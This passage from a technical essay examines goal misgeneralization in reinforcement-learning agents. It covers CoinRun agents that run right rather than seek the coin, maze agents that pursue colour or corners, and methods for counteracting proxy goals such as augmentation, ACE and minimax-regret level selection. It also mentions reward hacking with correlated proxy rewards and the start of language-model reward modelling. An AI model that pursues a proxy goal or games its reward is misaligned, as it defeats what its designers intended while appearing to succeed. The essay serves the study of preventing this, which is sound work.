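| Shift the image, keep the action | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Mirror the image, swap left and right in the action | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| Paint the coin somewhere else, keep the action | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| Move the coin in the game, recompute the reward | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |

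Shifting the image worked very well in the jumping game, but in CoinRun the coin is still to the agent's right and beside the wall after the shift.

Mirroring with swapped actions does better because it changes the target. The coin is now on the left and the target action is "left", so a policy that always goes right makes a mistake. *rQdia* (2025) notes that if an agent earns its reward for moving right, rotating the image may not preserve the reward. Mirroring can therefore separate "get the coin" from "go right", because it is valid only for the first goal. But the far wall moves to the left along with the coin, so mirroring cannot rule out "go to the far wall". In Langosco and colleagues' agent, mirroring would penalize what the policy had learned but not what the critic had learned.

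Painting the coin elsewhere while keeping the old action is worse, because it rules out only the intended goal. Moving the coin in the game rules out both proxies, and the agent doesn't always have to play the new level. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) describes methods that edit stored experience from simulated tasks, then recalculate the reward. In a simple two-dimensional task, one method moves the agent to a random position and checks whether it is now close enough to the goal. Only about 1.9% of random positions earn a reward, so another version puts the agent near the goal with a probability the designer chooses. Researchers also call these methods augmentation, but they change the situation as well as the picture, and they need a formula for the intended reward that a program can apply to cases that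 never occurred.

No published experiment appears to combine augmentation with moved coins. Such an experiment would need four groups of agents, trained with or without augmentation and with the coin moved in either none or 2% of the training levels. Each agent would then play ordinary levels, levels with moved coins, and levels with invisible coins to measure accidental pickups. If the reasoning above is right, augmentation should improve scores on ordinary levels whether or not training included moved coins, but without them it should not reliably reduce how often agents run past the coin. If it did produce a large and repeatable reduction, that would mean augmentation can usefully change a network's inductive bias, a possibility the equations don't rule out.

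### What an ordinary test score measures

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how well agents do on levels they have not seen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Even agents trained on the largest set did noticeably worse on new levels than on their training levels. The training and test levels came from the same distribution, with the coin at the far right in both.

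Let p be the probability that an agent reaches the end of a new level alive. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right both score 10p on average, because the coin is always at the end. A higher score therefore shows that p has risen, but not which goal the agent has.

Raileanu and colleagues report CoinRun scores on new levels for several methods. PPO alone averaged 8.5, so it reached the coin in about 85% of attempts. The simplest image augmentation raised this to 9.0, and Lee and colleagues' random filters raised it to 9.3, while UCB-DrAC stayed at 8.5. These differences are modest given the variation between training runs. Even a perfect 10 could come from an agent that had learned only to run right.

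Augmentation can add considerable skill. Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then changed only the background. PPO alone succeeded in 34.6% of attempts, compared with 78.1% when they added random filters and a penalty on differences in internal activity. In a larger experiment with unfamiliar scenery, their method reached 58.7%, compared with 39.8% for an older method that covers random rectangles of the image. Langosco and colleagues use a similar change, to the image's contrast, as their example of a capability failure in CoinRun. Augmentation can help with that failure, but in a level where the coin has been moved, it would only make an agent that had learned to run right better at getting past the coin to the far end.

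If the levels are designed differently, an ordinary score can show which goal the agent learned. Cobbe and colleagues also built a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across the platforms and the agent sometimes has to backtrack. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting all of them earns 9 more. An agent that only ran right would miss most of the available points, in both training and testing.

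### ACE: moved coins without rewards

Moving the coin requires someone to score the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this scoring with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trained with rewards on levels where the coin was always at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, mostly by moving right, and stored what it saw during the first 50 steps of each.

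ACE compared the stored images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate rated highly, and supply one bit of information by picking the one that deserved a reward. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate in place of a real reward.

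It then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, 16.2 percentage points above the simple program that moves right. The ordinary agent was 3.6 points above that program. A "prudent" version, which received no human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates, got the coin in 65.42%. Part of the improvement could come from extra practice on levels with moved coins, which the ordinary agent did not have. But the agent also turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent left behind, which suggests that its goal had changed too.

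ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how it constructs its candidates. They do say that it uses diversification, an approach with published examples. Such methods train several predictors that all fit the labelled data but rely on different features, and some of them use unlabelled data to find cases where the predictors disagree. If R₀ and R₁ are two candidate rewards, the method looks for

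R₀(x) = R₁(x) on every labelled example x, and R₀(x) ≠ R₁(x) on some unlabelled ones.

ACE could not use an unlabelled level with the coin beside the end wall to tell the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end, because both would give the level the same reward. It therefore still relied on levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. But nobody had to score those levels one by one, because a single human judgement about which candidate goal was intended applied to all of them. That judgement helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates.

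The prudent version did not need this judgement because an agent in CoinRun can often make progress toward both goals. If getting the coin meant giving up any chance of reaching the end, the average of the two rewards would not determine which to prefer. Trinh and colleagues' agent also depended on levels with moved coins. It never trained on them, but the expert it asked for help had learned where to go in those levels. Asking the expert at random moments worked about as well as any of the practical methods they tried for detecting an unfamiliar situation.

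## Yellow lines and gems: a feature that may be noise or goal

In CoinRun the designer wanted the coin, so running right was clearly the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze environment in which it is harder to say which goal is the proxy. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a new maze each time so that the agent could not learn to go to a fixed position instead. They then tested the agent in mazes that held a red diagonal line, which matched the training goal only in shape, and a yellow gem, which matched it only in colour.

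The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines. If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent generalized correctly. The training rewards were consistent with both goals, because the rewarded object in every level was both yellow and a line.

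### A thousand agents and three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the 89% figure. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. In many tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because the line was missing from its image.

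They built a simpler version without this fault. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. An agent on its way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

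First, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, with only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels, differing between them. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

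The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the training reward doesn't favour one over the other. On a black background, the choice of channel determines which test objects the agent can detect:

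| Objects in the test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red line and green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

The textures in the original backgrounds were not equally bright in all three colour channels, which may be why red and green lines gave different results. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected from the table. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents.

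Something besides the color channel must therefore matter. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

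Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who tested a few agents would probably never see such an agent, but retraining with a new seed could produce one.

A person looking at the maze would list "line" and "yellow" as the candidate goals, but some agents had apparently learned to look for anything bright in the green channel, which includes white and cyan objects as well as yellow ones.

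The preference for colour is not general either. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, shape usually mattered more, though this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that predicts such preferences from the training history. It uses a matrix M that records how much training on one feature raises the value of another. If g lists the features of the training object and x those of some other object, then for an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully,

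value of x ÷ value of g = (x · M · g) ÷ (g · M · g).

By Brown and Young's fitted numbers, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the training object's value and a red plus sign has 29%. Training on a red diamond reverses the order, with 42% for a blue diamond and 73% for a red plus sign. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. They argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this.

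### Randomizing colour or randomizing shape

Suppose the designer now augments the training images but keeps the old action as the target. Recolouring the line at random penalises only the policy that seeks yellow, while replacing its shape at random and leaving it yellow penalises only the policy that seeks lines, as with the pictures of bright dogs and dark cats. Augmentation can therefore settle this ambiguity, although it could not rule out running right in CoinRun.

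Randomizing colour teaches the agent to pursue lines, and randomizing shape teaches it to pursue yellow objects, whichever goal the designer intended. A designer who wanted the agent to pursue yellow objects but randomized their colour would teach it the wrong goal, and the agent could still get a perfect score on every training level. If only yellow lines should count, randomizing either feature is wrong, and randomizing both would teach the agent to go to any object.

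The images can't show which choice is right because, as with the colour of the coin, a feature is a "nuisance" or "goal-defining" only relative to a goal. This makes supplying an invariance less distinct from supplying data that separate two goals. A recoloured image with its old target does both, since it trains the learner to ignore colour and the two goals imply different targets for it.

The designer still has to make this decision when changing the game instead of the image. When the coin moves in CoinRun, the program can recompute the reward because the rule already refers to the coin. In the maze, training has only rewarded yellow lines, so before adding a red line to the game, the designer has to decide whether it earns 10 points. If it does, the new level teaches the agent to walk to a red line, as the recoloured image did, and in both cases the information about the goal comes from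 the designer.

The range of the alteration matters too. A designer might want an agent to seek lines, and recolour them yellow, green, cyan or white. These colours look varied to a person, but all four are bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel would still find every line. Adding red and blue lines would expose this reliance. The designer doesn't have to know about channels, but the set of colours has to be wide enough.

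Lee and colleagues use random filters that change the colours of the whole image, and they expect these filters to fail if an agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones that differ only in colour. But when they tried a version of CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid, the agent did well, even against new backgrounds. Their explanation is that it could use other factors, such as location, because the map was always the same. The agent may therefore have scored well by relying on a new proxy. If the gold and silver coins had swapped places, an agent relying on location would have collected the wrong ones.

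Some tasks that depend on colour survive the filters for the better reason that the filters preserve the relation between colours that the task requires. If an agent has to open each door with a key of the same colour, the filter changes the key and the door alike, so they still match.

### Content is whatever the alteration preserves

A theorem makes the designer's role explicit. It concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Researchers then use these outputs, called a representation, for other tasks. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the features behind an image into content c and style s. Some process f turns them into an image, and augmentation produces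 a second image with the same content:

x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′).

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The process f is smooth and reversible, so the image contains full information about c and s.
- The features vary continuously, and almost every combination of them can occur.
- Augmentation never changes c, and every style feature has some chance of changing.
- The learner knows how many content features there are.

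Content and style do not have to be independent. The kind of animal in a picture may affect its colour, for example. Now train a network g to minimise

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The first term penalises any output that depends on style, because style differs between the two images. On its own, it would allow a network that gives the same output for everything. The entropy term prevents this, since the outputs can spread as widely as possible only if they preserve all the differences in content. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result is g(x) = h(c) for some reversible function h. The network recovers all the information about content and nothing else, although it may encode that information in its own way.

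In the maze, if we treat shape and colour as continuous features, a designer who randomizes colour makes shape the content and colour the style, and randomizing shape reverses these roles. The theorem holds in both cases because von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as the part that augmentation always leaves unchanged. It therefore guarantees that the network will learn the designer's division between content and style, but not that this division suits the task.

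Real alterations also follow that division only roughly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, then measured how well the representation predicted each feature, where 1 is a perfect score. Networks trained with random colour distortion scored 0.61 for the object's position and 0.01 for the background's hue, while those trained with large random crops scored 0.09 for position and 1.00 for background hue.

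Neither alteration is meant to change the type of object in the picture, yet the score for object type was only 0.42 after colour distortion and 0.28 after cropping. Using both raised it to 0.97. When the researchers instead changed the hues in the underlying scene and regenerated the picture, the score was 1.00. They conclude that it can be hard to design changes to a finished image that preserve specific features.

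A designer who doesn't yet know the task may train a network to ignore a feature the task requires. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that standard contrastive training varies hue and brightness, although identifying a bird may require hue and estimating the time of day may require brightness. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this effect for rotation. They trained a network on photographs without labels, then tested whether a simple classifier could use the network's output to identify which of four orientations a picture was in. Accuracy was 61.1% with standard augmentation and 43.3% when they added random rotation, compared with 25% for guessing.

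One remedy is to postpone the decision about which features to ignore. The network has a shared part and several output branches. One branch learns to ignore every alteration to the image, while each of the others stays sensitive to one of them, so the shared part has to retain information about all of them. The labels for the later task then determine which features to use. When rotation was one of the alterations, this network identified the orientation in 65.2% of cases and recognised objects slightly better than the ordinary network trained with rotation. In the maze, such a network could preserve both colour and shape, but someone would still have to specify which one the agent should pursue.

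### Learning to ignore a change that matters

If the designer makes the wrong choice, the agent becomes invariant to something that should change its behaviour. Recolouring had this effect in the jumping game with red and green obstacles. The term for this in research on image classifiers is excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define it by comparison with an oracle, such as a person who gives the correct label. Let D(x) be the classifier's label for image x and o(x) the oracle's. An altered image x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

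D(x′) = D(x), but o(x′) ≠ o(x).

The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the reverse, a change that fools the classifier but would not alter a person's answer. Both definitions depend on the oracle, just as the labels in the maze depend on the designer's goal.

Excessive invariance can arise without augmentation. Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed which digit it was. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit.

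Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a classifier to resist small changes can also cause the problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this with human labellers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, it would give the original, correct label even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumes that changes of this size never turn one digit into another.

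The researchers wrote a program that altered 100 images within that limit, using the most similar image of a different digit as a guide. They also altered 50 images by hand and asked 40 people to label samples of the results. People reported a different digit from the original in 37% of cases for the program's images and 88% for the ones altered by hand. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, which is very good by the usual measure. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the ones altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the invariance it guaranteed was wrong for the task because it covered changes that can alter which digit people see.

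Among the program's images with changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of those where people's answers had changed, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues then added small rotations and shifts, which leave a digit the same, to the robustness training. These networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary one. A correct invariance can therefore make a false one harder to learn, but it did not remove the problem.

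Later work made such failures easier to find and traced some of them to common data augmentation. Jacobsen and colleagues had constructed their examples with specially built reversible networks, but *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) gives a method that works on networks in general. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) studies random cropping on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cropping raises average accuracy, but earlier studies had found that it lowered accuracy for some kinds of object by as much as 20%.

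Part of that loss arose because many photographs fit more than one label. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every correct label, the average drop for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5% to 1%. Some of the remaining errors came from crops that changed the right answer. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars.

An earlier attempted fix turned off augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy, such as "wheel". It failed because the misleading examples came from the photographs of cars. Cropping those photographs more mildly improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

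## Cheese mazes: how many separating levels training needs

In the maze with the yellow line, the designer first had to decide which goal was the intended one. Often the intended goal is clear and the reward specifies it correctly, but the agent still needs levels in which the proxy goal fails. The number needed depends on how the training method selects levels.

Langosco and colleagues studied a game in which a mouse, controlled by the agent, has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent that always trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was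 quite large.

The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the exact corner no longer reliably predicts where the cheese is once the region contains several squares. One possible explanation is that the agents learned to head for the corner and then look for cheese nearby. Each step of delay reduced the value of the reward by only 0.1%, so a five-step detour through the corner reduced it by about 0.5%. If so, moving the cheese a short way would rule out the goal of reaching the corner but not this similar proxy.

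### Measuring how far apart two goals are

For a given intended goal and proxy, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but this division doesn't show how much the proxy costs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore add a number C. Write V(π) for the return that policy π can expect in a level under the intended goal, and V* for the highest return possible there. The level is C-distinguishing if

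V(π) < V* − C for some policy π that is best for the proxy.

Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.999 for each step after the first. If the shortest path to the cheese takes 21 steps, V* is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. A policy that goes to the corner and stays there is best for the proxy but earns 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.98. When C is above 0, some levels are neither C-distinguishing nor non-distinguishing, because a policy that pursues the proxy loses some points but no more than C.

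A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing. When the trained agent is deployed, this share rises to β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. It is most dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely trains on the kind of level it will mostly face.

Both shares depend on which proxy the designer considers. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region, α became high for the proxy "reach the exact corner". But α was still 0 for the proxy "get the cheese if it is in the region, and otherwise go to the corner", because the cheese was always in the region.

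### Why one level in a hundred may not be enough

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. Training rarely reaches that maximum exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy within ε of the best average. They prove in Theorem 1 that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, training could produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best intended return there by more than β · C.

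For example, let 1% of training levels be distinguishing, and suppose that the best policy earns 0.98 in every level. A policy that always goes to the corner earns 0.98 in the other 99% of levels and nothing in the distinguishing ones. Its average is

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9702,

which is 0.0098 below the best. Even if each distinguishing level were worth a full point, the loss could not exceed 0.01. Training to within 0.01 of the best average therefore cannot exclude this policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy loses 0.98 per level.

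With a larger share of distinguishing levels, a policy would lose too much by failing all of them, but it could still fail some. If 10% of levels are distinguishing, it could fail a tenth of those, perhaps by ignoring cheese in one part of the maze, and lose no more than 0.01 on average.

Theorem 1 proves only that failure is possible. It leaves out inductive bias, which may lead training towards or away from the intended goal. Such biases can be specific. For example, of the features that Brown and Young tested in their maze agents, a cross shape influenced later choices the most and the colour black the least.

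Averages can hide rare failures outside games too. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) compares two self-driving models that learn by imitating human drivers. Model A predicts human driving on wide roads slightly better than model B, but is worse at avoiding rare hazards. These hazards are so rare that assigning a 50% probability to hitting one adds little to a model's average error, so A can score better than B while being far more dangerous.

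Their remedy is to replace the single average with many requirements, each with its own situations and its own limit on error. Better predictions on wide roads then can't make up for hitting obstacles. A maze designer could likewise set a separate requirement for levels with moved cheese, however rare they are, but would first have to think of moving the cheese.

### Choosing levels by regret

A designer can use regret to find distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy. A policy's regret in a level is V* − V(π), the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible. Suppose that a second program, the adversary, always chooses the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that always takes the shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a regret of about 0.98 when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore picks levels with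 the cheese elsewhere, and the agent can lower its regret only by learning to find the cheese.

The objective of this training is to make the agent's highest expected regret, over all distributions of levels, as low as possible. Its name is minimax expected regret. In Theorem 2, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, however small α was. The proof has three steps:

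1. The agent can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be the best possible in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, which makes 0 the lowest possible worst-case regret.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment levels are one of these distributions, so the policy loses at most ε there.

In the example, always going to the corner has a regret of 0.0098 on the training average but 0.98 against the adversary, so training to within 0.01 now excludes it. The converse also holds, since a policy within ε of the best on every distribution must be within ε of the best on minimax regret. If the adversary finds only levels with nearly the highest regret, the possible loss in deployment grows by the difference between the highest regret and the regret it found.

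The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 0.5, and no policy has a lower worst case. Minimax regret then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level, even if the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the objective can address this.

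An adversary that selected levels for low returns instead of high regret would favor mazes where walls cut the cheese off completely, and an agent learns nothing from those. When the researchers tried such an adversary in one of their games, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection under most training distributions, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that selects for high regret soon discards it.

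### Three games and three ways to pick levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, with random walls.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart |
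| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | There are 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, an attempt ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The agent's input is a stack of grids that mark where things are. Six show the dish and only one shows the cheese, which encourages the agent to rely on the dish.

Keys and Chests is based on a game by Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key each time. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen. The agent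 had come to value keys, which were useful only as a means to the intended goal of opening chests.

In the newer version, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate in this game. For example, if all 10 keys in a distinguishing level lie on the way to the chests, collecting every key takes no extra steps.

The researchers compared three training methods:

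- **Domain randomization** draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds the agent trains on levels from the collection.
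- **ACCEL** does the same, but also makes 12 small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on, and keeps the results if the estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could change a wall or move the mouse's starting place, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Calculating regret requires V*, which designers usually do not know. They can instead estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated V* exactly, by finding the shortest path in the cheese games and by comparing 21,600 possible collection orders per level in Keys and Chests.

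### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomization needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failure. With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

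The regret-based methods usually needed fewer separating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, 1% was enough for all of them, and some needed even less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every nonzero share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

Training in the cheese games lasted 200 million steps, in rounds of 256 levels with 128 steps each, which comes to about 1.6 million levels. If 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, only about 16 of them would be. Under domain randomization, the agent trains on each of these for only one round. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but it can keep the distinguishing ones, make copies with different walls, and train on them repeatedly.

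Regret-based training takes more computation because the agent also has to play levels just to estimate its regret. A run in the cheese games lasted about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization. Training longer with domain randomization helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, which fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. But with smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

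The researchers tested one agent from each setting on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents reached the cheese in more places with better methods and larger values of α, but some of the better agents still failed at some cheese positions.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate rises only after the agent has done well in a level, and with only 3 chests the agent rarely earns a high return by chance. Suppose the best route opens all three chests for a return of 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 1.0 in that level and now averages 0.9. Its true regret is 2.0, but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary passes over a level that the agent needs. This apparently affected ACCEL more than level replay, because ACCEL's edits gave the adversary more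 ways to follow a misleading estimate.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental challenge for this kind of training. It also describes the opposite error, in which the adversary concentrates on levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

A more recent proposal improves the estimate by giving credit for partial progress. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, use mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so that the agent has to fetch a key first. These mazes are hard, and random generation seldom produces them. Their method looks at the agent's value estimates along its path. If no reward arrives on the way and later rewards are not discounted, then

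regret ≥ highest value along the path − value at the start.

Suppose the agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start and 0.8 once it has the key, but it then gets lost and earns nothing. A better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5, even though the agent has never solved the maze. This reasoning requires accurate value estimates and a game without chance events.

The new estimate improved every regret-based method that Mead and colleagues tried. They also found that level replay fails in larger mazes because it relies on random generation to produce the hard levels. Their alternative, a program that learns to build each level while the agent explores it, did much better than existing methods as the mazes grew.

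Mead and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can solve hard levels, and one of their rules could cause trouble if the agent has learned a proxy goal. Value estimates can be too high in mazes that have no solution, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. An agent that always goes to the corner might never solve a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the rule would then discard the levels that could correct it. The value estimates may also be wrong in ways that reflect the proxy, like those of the CoinRun critic that valued the end wall.

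### Starting with no distinguishing levels

If the starting mixture contains no distinguishing levels, level replay has none to keep. ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version in which the last of the 12 edits moved the cheese to a random square, or made the corresponding change in the other games. The adversary then filled its collection with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, whether it used exact or estimated regret, and this could prevent goal misgeneralization.

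In another version of ACCEL, the last edit moved the cheese to a random square with probability α and otherwise put it back in the corner. This version could create distinguishing levels, which the ACCEL of the main experiments could not, but it did worse. When α was small, editing a copy of a distinguishing level nearly always turned it back into an ordinary level, so the adversary could not accumulate distinguishing levels by copying them.

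The designer has to let edits move the cheese, because Theorem 2 protects only against levels in the space that the adversary can search. The designer can do this without suspecting that the agent is relying on the corner.

### Why new walls and colours don't raise the share

Suppose a program chooses the walls and the cheese's position independently. If we ignore unsolvable mazes, α is the probability that the cheese is away from the corner, and it is the same whether the program can choose from ten wall patterns or ten million.

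A level with the cheese in the corner can't be distinguishing, however its walls are arranged. If the mouse can reach the corner, the shortest path there is also the shortest path to the cheese, and if it can't, every policy earns 0 under both goals. New walls can even lower α, because a level with the cheese elsewhere stops being distinguishing if they cut the cheese off. Varied walls make the agent more skilled, as varied platforms did in CoinRun, but correcting its goal requires what Langosco and colleagues call "diversity of a different sort".

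Recolouring the picture doesn't change α either, because the cheese and the paths to it stay where they are. But it may change which goal an agent learns. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of input grids that showed the dish. With one grid each for the dish and the cheese, even domain randomization did fairly well at small values of α. Adding more grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

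The extra grids did not alter any of the levels, so they must have changed the agents' inductive bias. This makes it more plausible that image augmentation could also change that bias.

### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, but they do not assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance. This training is easy in a simulator, which can produce a very wide range of situations. If no such level is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help.

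They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. The adversary calculates regret from the reward, so a mistake in the reward would lead the method to train the wrong behavior. If the program for Keys and Chests wrongly gave points for surplus keys, an agent that ignored them would have high regret, and training would teach it to collect them. A simple rule gives the right reward in any level of these games, but no such rule exists for the questions that Friedl and colleagues study, where the designer may not know which answers are true.

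*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests applying minimax regret to uncertainty about the reward itself. The designer's reward is correlated with the true one, but the designer may be wrong about how strongly. The adversary would choose the strength of the correlation instead of a level, and the agent would learn to keep its regret low for every possible strength. The paper leaves this to future work, and the main difficulty is estimating how often a policy visits each situation.

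## Reward models: separate training pairs for sensitivity and for invariance

Unlike these games, most questions that people ask a language model come with no simple rule for the correct reward, so developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to estimate how good an answer is. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to give each answer A to a question Q a score s(Q, A). The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that people prefer A₁ to A₂:

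P(A₁ preferred to A₂) = σ(s(Q, A₁) − s(Q, A₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one leads by 2 points, its probability is about 0.88. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

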